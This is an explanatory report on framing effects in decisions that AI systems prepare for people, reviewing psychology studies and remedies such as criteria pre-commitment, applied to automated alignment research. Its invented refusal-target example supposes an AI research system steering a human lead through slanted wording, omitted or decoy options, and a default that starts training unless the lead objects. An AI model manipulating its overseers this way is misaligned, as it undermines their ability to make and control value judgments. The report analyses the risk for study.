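# Remedies for framing in decisions that AI systems prepare for people, and how well they work

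## How a prepared decision steers the person who makes it

A prepared decision is a choice that one party makes from options and descriptions that another party has drawn up. Patients make such decisions when a surgeon sets out the possible treatments, and ministers make them when civil servants send up a paper with three options. The arrangement saves work, since the person who decides rarely has time to search for alternatives or check the figures. It also gives the preparer influence over the outcome, even without lying or intending to influence it. AI systems now do a good deal of this preparation by searching for, comparing and summarising the options from which a person then chooses.

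Psychologists have studied this influence mostly as the framing effect, in which the way options are described changes what people choose. It matters most in normative decisions, where the right answer depends on what people value and not only on the facts. If a bad summary leads an engineer to choose the wrong steel, problems with the bridge eventually reveal the mistake, but nothing comparable exposes a skewed choice between liberty and safety. A decision-maker can try four remedies: fixing the criteria before seeing the options, getting rival lists of options from independently trained AI models, reading more than one description of each option, and looking for reasons why a first judgment may be wrong. How much any of them can help depends on how the steering works and how strong it is.

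### The same facts in different words

The standard demonstration of framing is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 152 students a story in which the United States prepares for a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die, while the gamble offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme. Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as losing 400, so both groups faced the same choice. The frame gap,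 which is the difference between the shares of people who choose an option under each frame, was 50 percentage points.

Descriptions like these are equivalency frames, which are logically equivalent ways of stating one fact, such as 95% employed and 5% unemployed. Tversky and Kahneman traced the effect to the way people value outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Square roots can roughly illustrate this, though they are not Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Saving 200 people is then worth √200, about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, about 8.2, so the sure programme seems better. When the same outcomes are stated as deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh √400, or 20, while a two-in-three chance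 of 600 deaths weighs √600 × 2/3, about 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad. The change of wording only moves the reference point. The full theory also gives probabilities their own weights, which strengthen both preferences here.

Framing can change choices even when no option is a gamble. In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) asked respondents to choose between two economic programmes, one with lower unemployment but higher inflation than the other. That programme was chosen by 46% of respondents when the question gave employment rates (95% against 90%), and by 64% when it gave unemployment rates (5% against 10%). The likely reason is that 5 is half of 10, whereas 95 is only slightly more than 90.

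The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated, but at a smaller size. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 teams repeated the problem, the pooled effect was between 53% and 67% of the original. Gaines also ran a new version about relaxing coronavirus restrictions on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This result was unusual, since most of the eleven other published estimates from that year were at least as large as the 36-team figure, though none reached the original. Expertise does not obviously protect people from the effect, since Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

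Some critics object that supposedly equivalent frames are not equivalent, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. Someone who describes a programme by the lives it would save may be hinting that it is a good one. The critics may well be right, and if so, the respondents were more reasonable than they seem. But such a hint can still steer a person who relies on a preparer and absorbs it without noticing.

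### Which considerations come up

A description can also steer people by stressing one relevant consideration over others. People's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether someone presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. They tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it means higher taxes. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives both examples and calls such descriptions emphasis frames. Emphasis frames, also called issue frames, differ from one another in content as well as wording.

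That difference helps determine whether a changed choice is a mistake. An equivalency effect violates what Druckman calls preference invariance, the requirement that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a question's wording. Someone who would allow the rally on grounds of free speech, but has second thoughts on hearing about the risk of violence, does not violate this requirement. Both considerations are real, and a reminder of one is a reason to think again. Druckman concludes that citizens use frames competently, except in isolated cases.

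A decision-maker who hears only about safety can reason without a flaw and still make a choice that one mention of free speech would have changed. Issue frames like this are also harder to undo than frames that only reword a fact. Anyone who reads "5% unemployed" can subtract from 100 to get "95% employed", but a reader has no similar way to recover a consideration that the preparer left out.

### What is on the list

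Apart from the wording, the preparer controls the option set, the list of alternatives that the decision-maker sees. The bluntest way to steer with it is omission. Nobody picks an option that is not on the list, and it takes no experiment to establish that much. A less obvious question is whether people add the missing options for themselves, and one of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems suggests that they often do not. They asked 150 people to make two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The commonest pair, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the gamble on the loss. Only 3% chose the reverse. Yet the reverse is better whatever happens, because the two pairs work out as follows:

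- the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760;
- the unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

When the researchers showed another 86 people the two combined packages, all of them chose the better one. The first group could have worked out the same packages with a little addition, and the instructions encouraged them to.

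Adding an option can also steer people's choices, even if hardly anybody wants it. In the attraction effect, an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it most resembles. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered people a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516. Some people also saw a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble on both counts. Adding it raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. But when the researchers drew the probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the extra option made no difference. They also found no attraction effect in 19 further studies with things like fruit, drinks and photographs of hotel rooms. They suspected the effect is limited to artificial displays that give every quality as a number.

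Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,293 people in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, with a design that the journal had accepted before they collected the data. The effect was robust across their conditions, which included bar charts as well as tables of figures, but its strength varied with the type of display and the order of the options on the page. Frederick and colleagues therefore probably defined the effect's limits too narrowly, though a bar chart is still much closer to a number than a bruised apple is. An AI system's comparison of policies or designs will usually consist of numbers and charts, where the effect is most likely to appear.

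The order of questions can itself change people's answers. In the classic case, an American survey, 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters into the country to send back the news as they saw it, compared with 73% of those who had just answered whether Russia should admit American reporters. Druckman considers this closer to an issue frame, because the earlier question brings even-handedness to mind. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies, the earliest from 1996, in which the order of scenarios also changed people's moral judgments of them.

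A prepared decision can also steer people through its default, the option that takes effect if they do nothing. In a well-known organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the default of not donating. The same article cites a company where 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. According to Columbia Business School, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 default studies with 73,675 participants and found an average shift of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. *The Limits of Defaults* adds that recent work has found smaller and less consistent effects.

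### How strong the effect is on moral judgments

Most normative decisions resemble moral judgments more than choices between gambles or consumer products, so the most relevant evidence on the size of framing effects comes from McDonald and colleagues. They pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing a positive description of a moral scenario (lives saved) with an equivalent negative one (lives lost). When different people saw the two frames, the average effect was d = 0.50. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If a choice splits people about evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that the share choosing an option differs by roughly 20 percentage points between frames.

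That figure is almost certainly too high. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with weak effects were missing from the literature, and that a suspicious number of results sat right at the threshold of statistical significance. Both suggest that journals, or the researchers themselves, had filtered out failed studies. When they corrected for this by adding estimates for 93 missing studies, the effect fell to d = 0.22, or a gap of about 9 percentage points on an evenly split choice. Much of the evidence on moral framing also rests on a single scenario, since 207 of the 243 effect sizes in their comparison of scenarios came from the disease problem or close variants of it. The average over all scenarios other than the original was a little lower (0.46 against 0.55, before any correction).

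Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words* covers 35 studies with 16,342 participants, all of them health consumers, and concludes that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what people do. The evidence was of low to moderate quality, and the search for studies stopped in October 2007. Most of the results on behaviour come from 16 studies of messages about acting or failing to act, such as "screening prolongs your survival" against "not being screened shortens it". Their pooled effect was −0.06, and the true effect could easily be zero. Only one study measured behaviour when the same facts were simply reworded, as in the disease problem. Eleven studies of such rewording measured how persuasive people found the message, and they also showed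 little or no difference.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Whether someone goes for a screening test weeks after reading a leaflet depends on transport, fear and free time, so the effect of the leaflet's wording can easily fade. In a prepared decision, the person reads the description and chooses immediately, which is much closer to what McDonald and colleagues measured. Cochrane's result is still a good reason not to expect gaps of 50 points. A fairer guess is closer to 10, with wide variation from case to case. A gap of that size means a modest chance that the wording changes one person's decision, but the shifts could add up in the same direction when an organisation sends hundreds of decisions through one AI system with consistent habits of phrasing.

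### Value choices in automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of this work. They propose experiments, write the code, train and test models, grade the results and draft the conclusions, while people set the direction and approve or reject what comes back. Parts of ordinary alignment research already work this way. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles that people wrote, and a model's ratings then replace much of the human rating. The further such automation goes, the more people's work consists of making decisions that AI systems have prepared. It matters how many of those decisions are normative, apart from the worry that automated research may mislead its overseers about the facts.

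Burns and colleagues (2023), who studied how weak supervisors might train stronger models, wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote that line as typical of the field in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment and found that 79% never define or describe values and 91% name no group of people whose values should count. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined values. Even so, it is clear that few authors write down their value judgments, though their research may still contain them.

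In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that the field is full of "mixed claims", a term from the philosophy of wellbeing research for claims that contain a value judgment. Calling a system aligned is a mixed claim because it means that the system's behaviour is desirable in some respect. A common standard in the field is that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. Suppose an experiment shows that a training method makes a model more helpful, where "helpful" means that users rated the answers highly. Someone who thinks that long, demanding answers often help people more than their ratings suggest will doubt the result, and collecting more ratings will not settle the disagreement. The disagreement can even affect general findings, such as how hard it is to align a model by a given method, since some conceptions of helpfulness are harder to train for than others.

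Dung's other argument is that researchers must make a value judgment when they decide whether the evidence is good enough to call a system safe. They can err by passing a dangerous system or by failing a safe one, and choices of method and threshold that make one error rarer make the other more common. Which choices to make depends on how bad each error would be. Dung thinks passing a misaligned system will often be the worse error, but allows that the reverse is conceivable.

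One reasonable reply is that researchers could state their results conditionally, as in "If helpfulness means high user ratings, then this method increases helpfulness." Such a statement is purely empirical and leaves the choice of assumption to others. Dung's main answer is that researchers do not write this way. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies that Dung reviews labels an assumption as ethical or presents its conclusions as depending on one. Dung also doubts that anyone could follow this policy completely, because value judgments enter at so many steps that the conditions would become unmanageable, and because deciding which alternative assumptions to mention requires a value judgment. Dung still recommends the practice for a few important and contested assumptions.

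The reply seems right about what careful researchers could do, and following it would make the value judgments easier to see. But someone eventually still has to decide to train or release a particular model, and must then choose one set of values for the "if". When an AI system has written, selected and ordered the conditionals, the person who fills in the values is making a prepared decision.

### The refusal-target example

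An invented example makes this concrete. An AI research system has tested two policies for when a chatbot should refuse a request, and a human research lead must choose one of them as the target for training. In this invented case the results, for every 100 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, are these:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 97 | 94 |
| Harmful requests let through | 3 | 6 |
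| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 600 | 150 |
| Legitimate requests answered | 9,400 | 9,850 |

Policy A stops three more harmful requests than policy B but wrongly refuses 450 more legitimate ones, which is 150 wrong refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. Policy A is therefore better only if the lead would accept more than 150 wrong refusals to stop one more harmful request. The test results can't determine how many the lead would accept, because that depends on what the harmful requests would have led to, who loses out from the refusals, and how much the lead cares about each.

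An accurate summary of the results can push the lead toward either policy. Stopping 97 or 94 harmful requests sounds like a small difference, while letting through 3 or 6 sounds like a doubling, for the same reason that 5% and 10% unemployment look further apart than 95% and 90% employment. Similarly, it sounds tolerable that policy A answers 94% of legitimate requests against 98.5%, but less so that it wrongly refuses four times as many. A summary that reports failures for harmful requests and successes for legitimate ones favours policy A, and the opposite pairing favours policy B. The mix of requests also matters. If real traffic held 100,000 legitimate requests for every 100 harmful ones, the break-even rate would be 1,500 instead of 150, and a reader couldn't tell the real mix from the table alone.

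In the invented example, the AI system could also steer the lead through the options it lists and the way it presents them. It might leave out a policy under which the chatbot asks the user a question before refusing. It might add a policy that stops 96 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 650 legitimate ones. This policy is worse than policy A on both counts, so including it could make A look better next to policy B. The system might open with a paragraph about a recent misuse scandal, or with one about nurses who could not get an answer about drug doses. Or it might close by saying that training on policy A will begin on Monday unless the lead objects.

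## Judging whether a remedy worked when no choice is correct

Suppose that the research lead in the invented refusal-target example tries one of the four remedies and then chooses policy B. Nobody can tell whether the remedy led to a better choice by checking the result. Researchers can test a remedy for bad forecasts by waiting for the true figure and seeing whether the remedy brought the forecasts closer to it, but no true figure exists for the choice between policies A and B. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that a choice can be inaccurate only where there is a standard of accuracy.

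The lead's choice could be judged against the lead's own values. In the invented example, the lead's exchange rate is the number of wrongly refused legitimate requests that the lead would accept to stop one more harmful request. The break-even rate between the policies is 150, so a lead whose rate is 200 should choose A and one whose rate is 100 should choose B. An observer who saw only the choice, and not the exchange rate, couldn't tell whether it was a mistake.

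The lead may also have no exact exchange rate. McKenzie and colleagues give two reasons why people's values often don't rank the options. Values can be imprecise, as when somebody thinks a hat is worth between $10 and $20. They can also conflict, as for Sartre's student, who felt a duty to fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother. If the lead would accept "somewhere between 100 and 200" wrong refusals, the break-even rate of 150 falls inside that range, and the lead's values favour neither policy. The lead could then choose policy A after reading one summary and policy B after reading another, and neither choice would be an error.

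Some choices are wrong by almost anyone's values, such as choosing the extra policy in the invented example, which is worse than policy A in both respects. Most people who answered Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles made this kind of mistake. Researchers can count such mistakes, but they can't use the count to judge choices like the one between A and B, where each option is better in one respect.

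Even when neither choice is an error, a test can measure how much the wording influences people. This influence matters because if the lead's values leave the question open, whoever writes the summary decides it.

### Measuring the gap and the shift

Imagine that a team recruits a panel to test two remedies on the refusal-target choice. Half of the panel reads the summary that favours policy A, and the other half reads the summary that favours policy B. Some people in each half choose without a remedy, some use remedy one and some use remedy two. All the figures for this panel are invented:

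| | No remedy | Remedy one | Remedy two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A after the summary favouring A | 62% | 52% | 70% |
| Choose A after the summary favouring B | 38% | 46% | 68% |
| Frame gap | 24 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| Proportional reduction in the gap | – | 75% | 92% |
| Average share choosing A | 50% | 49% | 69% |
| Shift in the average | – | −1 point | +19 points |

The proportional reduction is the fraction of the original gap that the remedy removes. Remedy one reduces the gap from 24 to 6, so its proportional reduction is 1 − 6/24, or 75%. The shift in the average choice is the average share choosing A with the remedy minus the average share without it. Both measures also work for dual framing, in which people read two opposed descriptions before choosing, because there can still be a gap between people who read one description first and people who read the other first.

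Remedy two is better if judged only by the gap, but it also moved the panel 19 points towards policy A. A remedy could do this by, for example, asking everybody to imagine what might happen after a harmful request got through, but not to imagine a nurse who could not get an answer. The two summaries would then matter less because the remedy had become the stronger influence.

The proportional reduction can also mislead when the original gap is small. If a remedy had cut the 5-point gap in Gaines's pandemic experiment to 3 points, the 2-point change would have meant almost nothing, even though it would have been a 40% reduction.

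### Why a closed gap does not prove neutrality

Deleting policy B from the list would close the frame gap. Everybody would then choose A after either summary, and the proportional reduction would be 100%. This result would clearly not be neutral, but someone who measured only the gap could not tell it from a real success.

A remedy could shift the average without being biased, for example by reminding people of something relevant that both summaries left out. The average without a remedy is also not a neutral starting point. In the organ donation experiment, the share choosing to donate averaged 62% across the two defaults but was 79% when there was no default. Similarly, the 50% in the invented panel may differ from the share who would choose policy A if nobody steered them.

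The choices under the two summaries set some limits on what the panel might want. If nobody reacts against a summary by choosing the policy it disfavours, 38% of the untreated panel would choose A after either summary, 38% would choose B after either summary, and the remaining 24% would follow the wording. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that assumptions of varying strength allow researchers to infer the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames. Inferring what the whole population prefers also requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame.

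Without that knowledge, the share of the invented panel that prefers A could be anywhere from 38% to 62%. Remedy one's average of 49% is within this range, but remedy two's 69% is above it, so remedy two must have done more than remove the influence of the wording. It may have informed people or pressured them, and the team would have to read the remedy closely to find out which.

The assumption that nobody reacts against a summary can also be wrong. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025), a paper on marketing, notes that people respond to the same frame in different ways, and that it is hard to tell from total sales who responded. In the refusal-target case, a fifth of the panel might choose A only after reading the summary favouring A, while a different fifth might distrust that summary and choose A only after reading the other one. The frame gap would then be zero, even though the wording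 decided the choice for two-fifths of the panel.

Showing both frames to the same people reveals some of this movement. When McKenzie and colleagues did this with a version of the disease problem, 71% chose the sure programme in the "saved" frame and 55% in the "die" frame. About 20% of participants switched, so the 16-point gap understated how many people the wording affected. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. Another weakness of the method is that people who notice the repetition may make their answers match.

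### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed to detect a frame gap grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If shares p₁ and p₂ choose an option under the two frames, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional standards. The first is 80% power, which means the test detects a real gap of the stated size four times in five. The second is a two-sided 5% significance level, which means that when no gap exists, the test wrongly finds one, in either direction, one time in twenty. Detecting a gap of 47% against 12% then takes about 23 people per group, while detecting a gap of 37% against 30% takes about 710.

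Testing a remedy takes more people than detecting a gap, because the researchers must compare the gap with the remedy to the gap without it. That takes four groups, since each of the two frames is tested with and without the remedy. In the invented panel, remedy one cut the gap from 24 points to 6, and detecting that effect would take about 235 people per group, or 940 in all. Telling remedy one's remaining gap of 6 points from remedy two's 2 points would take about 18,000 people. Detecting remedy two's 19-point shift in the average would take about 200. Detecting a shift in the average takes roughly a quarter as many people as detecting a change of the same size in the gap, so a study large enough to measure the gap can also measure the shift without more people.

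A committee of five cannot run such a test on itself. Suppose three members read one summary and all choose A, while two read the other and both choose B. This is the most extreme result possible, but it would happen by chance one time in ten if three of the five had favoured A all along. The members will also discuss the matter and reach a single decision, so they will have no second decision to compare it with.

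The committee can instead have the summaries tested on a stand-in panel before it reads them. If one draft moves a panel of several hundred people 20 points towards policy A, the preparer should probably rewrite it. Testing on a panel can also show whether a remedy shifts the average, but not whether the wording swayed a particular committee member. Even if most of the panel prefers policy A, that is no evidence that the committee should choose it, since the panel may weigh the trade-offs differently.

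Stand-ins also need to know roughly what the committee knows. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, probably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. The same people were no less sensitive than others to the framing of a medical treatment. Stand-ins who lack specialist knowledge could therefore overstate how much the wording affects specialists who know what refusal rates are normal. But specialists may lose that protection when a decision falls outside their field.

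Research on doctors has often relied on stand-ins of this kind. The systematic review *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* found that only 34% of the studies it covered tested medical personnel, and that most of the evidence came from hypothetical cases.

### When it is reasonable to respond to a frame

So far, this report has treated the frame gap as unwanted influence. One objection is that a speaker's choice of words carries information. Sher and McKenzie (2006) developed this objection into a full argument in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. They argue that rational people must treat two logically equivalent frames alike only if the frames are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

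If speakers use frame "A" more often when some fact is true than when it is false, then hearing "A" should make a listener more confident of that fact than hearing "B" would. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to report the colour that had come up more often than they would expect from their die.

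Suppose a listener initially thinks the two dice are equally likely. On hearing "black came up three times", they should put the chance of a mostly white die at 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. On hearing "white came up three times", they should put it at 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. Two accurate reports of the same six rolls can therefore justify very different conclusions about the die.

Speakers also reveal their attitudes through the frame they choose. People who read about an impressive research team were more likely to describe its record by its successes than people who read about a hopeless team with the same success rate. In the disease problem, 81% of those who preferred the sure programme described its outcome in lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

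Listeners pick up these hints, and the hints alone can produce a framing effect. In the basketball experiment, some participants guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who had read "made 40%" guessed lower than those who had read "missed 60%". The researchers passed each guess to another participant, along with a full description of the player's made and missed shots. The participants who received the guesses saw no one-sided wording, yet they valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made".

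The argument is weaker for the disease problem itself, where both programmes appear in the same frame. Nobody has shown that describing both in lives saved hints at the sure one in particular. McKenzie and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2025, and for this problem they rely on incomplete preferences instead.

The evidence is mixed for Kahneman and Tversky's view that people who show a framing effect wish they did not. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half of the participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words, and reading arguments for and against made no significant difference.

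Experiments assign frames at random, so the frame carries no information, although participants have no way of knowing that. At work, a colleague's wording is often informative, and a remedy that taught people to ignore it would deprive them of useful information. The frame gap does not measure that loss.

An AI system's wording is harder to interpret. A language model learns from human writing, so it may well write "lets through 6" when 6 is unusually many, and the lead would then be right to treat the phrase as evidence of that. But the phrase could equally come from a template or from the wording of the lead's request, and carry no information about the policies. It could also reflect a bias towards policy A from the system's training. The phrase would then amount to a recommendation, and the lead would be taking advice on a value judgment that a person was supposed to make.

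People do not reliably discount hints that carry no information. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect shrank consistently when the speaker and the listener had competing interests, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. If people respond to AI systems in the same way, a lead who regards the system as a helpful assistant may follow its wording even after learning that the wording came from a template.

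People can notice what a sentence implies and still reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys are the standard. Participants who were better at detecting such implications were generally more likely to accept them. Among those who did not name the sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% said that boys were naturally better when boys were the standard, and 35% when girls were, a gap of 42 points. The gap was 22 points among those who did name them. In a second experiment, which used groups with no such stereotype, naming the sentences did not shrink the effect. People apparently need a reason to reject an implication as well as the ability to notice it.

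In practice, the lead can get the hints stated openly by asking the AI system what refusal rates are typical, and whether it recommends one of the policies and why. The lead can then check the rates against other sources and treat the recommendation as advice, separate from the facts.

### What the reviews of remedies cover

Most research on remedies concerns decisions that have a right answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experimental studies published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested debiasing, which gives the decision-maker training, warnings or feedback. Another 62 tested choice architecture, which redesigns the choice, for instance by changing the default or turning figures into a chart, and 6 combined the two. Fasolo and colleagues report that both approaches can reduce every type of bias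 the review covered, including framing effects. But none of the studies compared debiasing with choice architecture, so the review cannot establish which works better.

The review also excluded studies in which the best option depended on a person's own preferences, such as how much risk to accept. Most normative decisions are of this kind, so the review's encouraging results do not carry over to them directly. Choice architecture, as Fasolo and colleagues define it, requires somebody to identify the less biased option beforehand and make it easier to choose. Nobody can do that for policies A and B without making the lead's value judgment for them. Fasolo and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that debiasing suits such cases better. A preparer can still redesign the materials without favouring an option, by adding a rival list of options or a second description.

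The debiasing studies were also small, averaging 232 participants against 2,254 for choice architecture. If a study split 232 people evenly into four groups, it would have less than a 30% chance of detecting remedy one's effect in the invented panel. Many of the studies dealt with other biases and used measures that need fewer people, so their size does not discredit them, but a study that small could easily miss a large reduction in a frame gap. Only two of the 100 studies tested groups, and 23 of the 32 debiasing studies took place in a laboratory. Fasolo and colleagues left out computerised decision support and named AI tools as a subject for later research.

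*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) reviewed 87 studies on health decisions, and the remedy was at least partly successful in 60 of them. But only 14 of the studies targeted framing effects, and only 13 tested health professionals. The studies' quality scores ranged from 26.2% to 92.9%. An earlier version of the review, *Debiasing Medical Judgments and Decision-Making* (2016), covered 67 experiments and counted 27 full and 17 partial successes. It also criticised the experiments for using unrepresentative samples, such as students, and for rarely explaining how they chose their sample size.

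A count of successes gives little information about the size of the effects, and it depends on each study's definition of success. Remedy two in the invented panel would count as a success in any study that measured only the frame gap.

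## Fixing the criteria before seeing the options

People sometimes choose an option first and then decide that its strengths are what matter. A manager who likes a candidate with a law degree may conclude that the job requires legal training, but would have stressed practical experience if the same candidate had offered that instead. Either conclusion is easy to defend, and the manager may sincerely believe it. This habit strengthens the effect of a slanted description. In the invented refusal-target example, a summary that makes policy A attractive at first glance can also make the research lead give more weight to policy A's strengths. The lead can then justify the choice by those strengths, without referring to the summary's wording.

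Criteria pre-commitment means writing down what will count, and how much, before seeing the options. A manager who has written that practical experience counts double can't easily decide later that it hardly matters.

### Redefining merit to fit a favourite

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) is the best-known demonstration of this habit. Participants judged applicants for police chief. A streetwise applicant had 15 years as an officer in the town and had served on the homicide squad, but had only a two-year college degree and spoke poorly in public. An educated applicant had a law degree and 20 years in police administration, but only three years on the street. The researchers varied whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Participants favoured men, but didn't see a man as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. Instead, they changed their view of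 the job, rating credentials as more important when a male applicant had them. In a second study, on a job stereotyped as female, professor of women's studies, the criteria shifted in favour of women.

In the third study, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. Advocates of the remedy usually cite this result, but the samples were small, which makes the study a poor test of whether the remedy reduces discrimination. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022), who studied how a university department hired engineers, knew of no other study showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias in evaluating candidates.

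A much larger replication then failed. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues reran the police chief experiment with the original scenarios and a planned sample of 3,000 American adults. Each participant read about one applicant, named Brian or Karen, who was either streetwise or educated. If people bend the criteria towards Brian, they should rate education as more important when he is educated and street experience as more important when he is streetwise, but not do the same for Karen. This pattern did not appear overall. Male participants slightly preferred Karen (d = −0.13, with positive values favouring Brian), and female participants had no consistent preference (d = 0.02). Of the 194 scientists who made forecasts, 184 had expected male participants to prefer Brian.

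Part of the original mechanism survived, in that participants who considered themselves highly objective shifted the criteria, but they did so in Karen's favour. Tierney and colleagues suspect that many people now guess what such a study is about and try not to look sexist. Their evidence is that participants who had taken part in a similar study favoured the woman more strongly. Attitudes may also have changed in the 15 years between the experiments, or the original finding may have been a fluke. Hostility to the theory is an unlikely explanation, because Uhlmann was on the replication team.

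The replication did not include the commitment test, so the most important finding for this remedy still appears to rest on one small experiment. The bias that commitment removed in that experiment did not appear in the larger replication.

### A larger test of commitment

Better evidence comes from research on how people judge scientific studies. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) tested commitment on 1,514 adults, who read about two supposed studies of whether young children do better at home or in day care. One study assigned children at random, the other matched similar children statistically, and the two favoured opposite conclusions. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results.

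Participants who made no commitment rated a study more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. This link disappeared among participants who had committed themselves, who also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Ebersole had announced the main analyses in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Earlier experiments in the same series used a difficult anagram task. People who predicted their score beforehand were further off than people who reported a prediction afterwards, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. People who report a prediction only afterwards apparently shift it towards the actual result, which a written record prevents.

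The child care experiment is the strongest support for pre-commitment, but it concerned a factual question and provides little evidence about people who want a particular answer. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data for participants who believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people judge evidence by what they hope is true. In the reanalysis they judged it by what they already believed, so there was no wishful thinking for commitment to remove. A research lead who badly wants policy B to win, perhaps because the team's product would be more popular, might bias the criteria in a way that this experiment didn't test.

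It can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-founded belief. If twenty good studies agree and a new one does not, the new one's method deserves closer scrutiny. Committing to criteria in advance prevents this reasonable response along with the unreasonable ones. This is less of a worry for normative decisions. A surprising result may be evidence of a bad method, but if policy A comes out best under someone's criteria, that is not in itself evidence that the criteria are wrong, though it can be a reason to look for a consideration they left out.

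### What happened when a department adopted a rubric

Many universities now ask hiring committees to use a rubric, a scoring form whose criteria the committee fixes before it rates the candidates. The engineering department that Blair-Loy and colleagues studied used one with six headings: research productivity, research impact, teaching ability, contributions to diversity, potential for collaboration and overall impression. Members of the department scored each semifinalist from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent) under every heading. The department's hires before and after it adopted the rubric were as follows:

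| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years | 4 years |
| Searches | 8 | 4 |
| Men hired | 8 | 6 |
| Women hired | 1 | 3 |

The change is in the hoped-for direction, but only 18 people were hired, four of them women. If the rubric had made no difference, and the women were equally likely to be any of those hired, three or more of the women would have been hired in the second period about 29% of the time.

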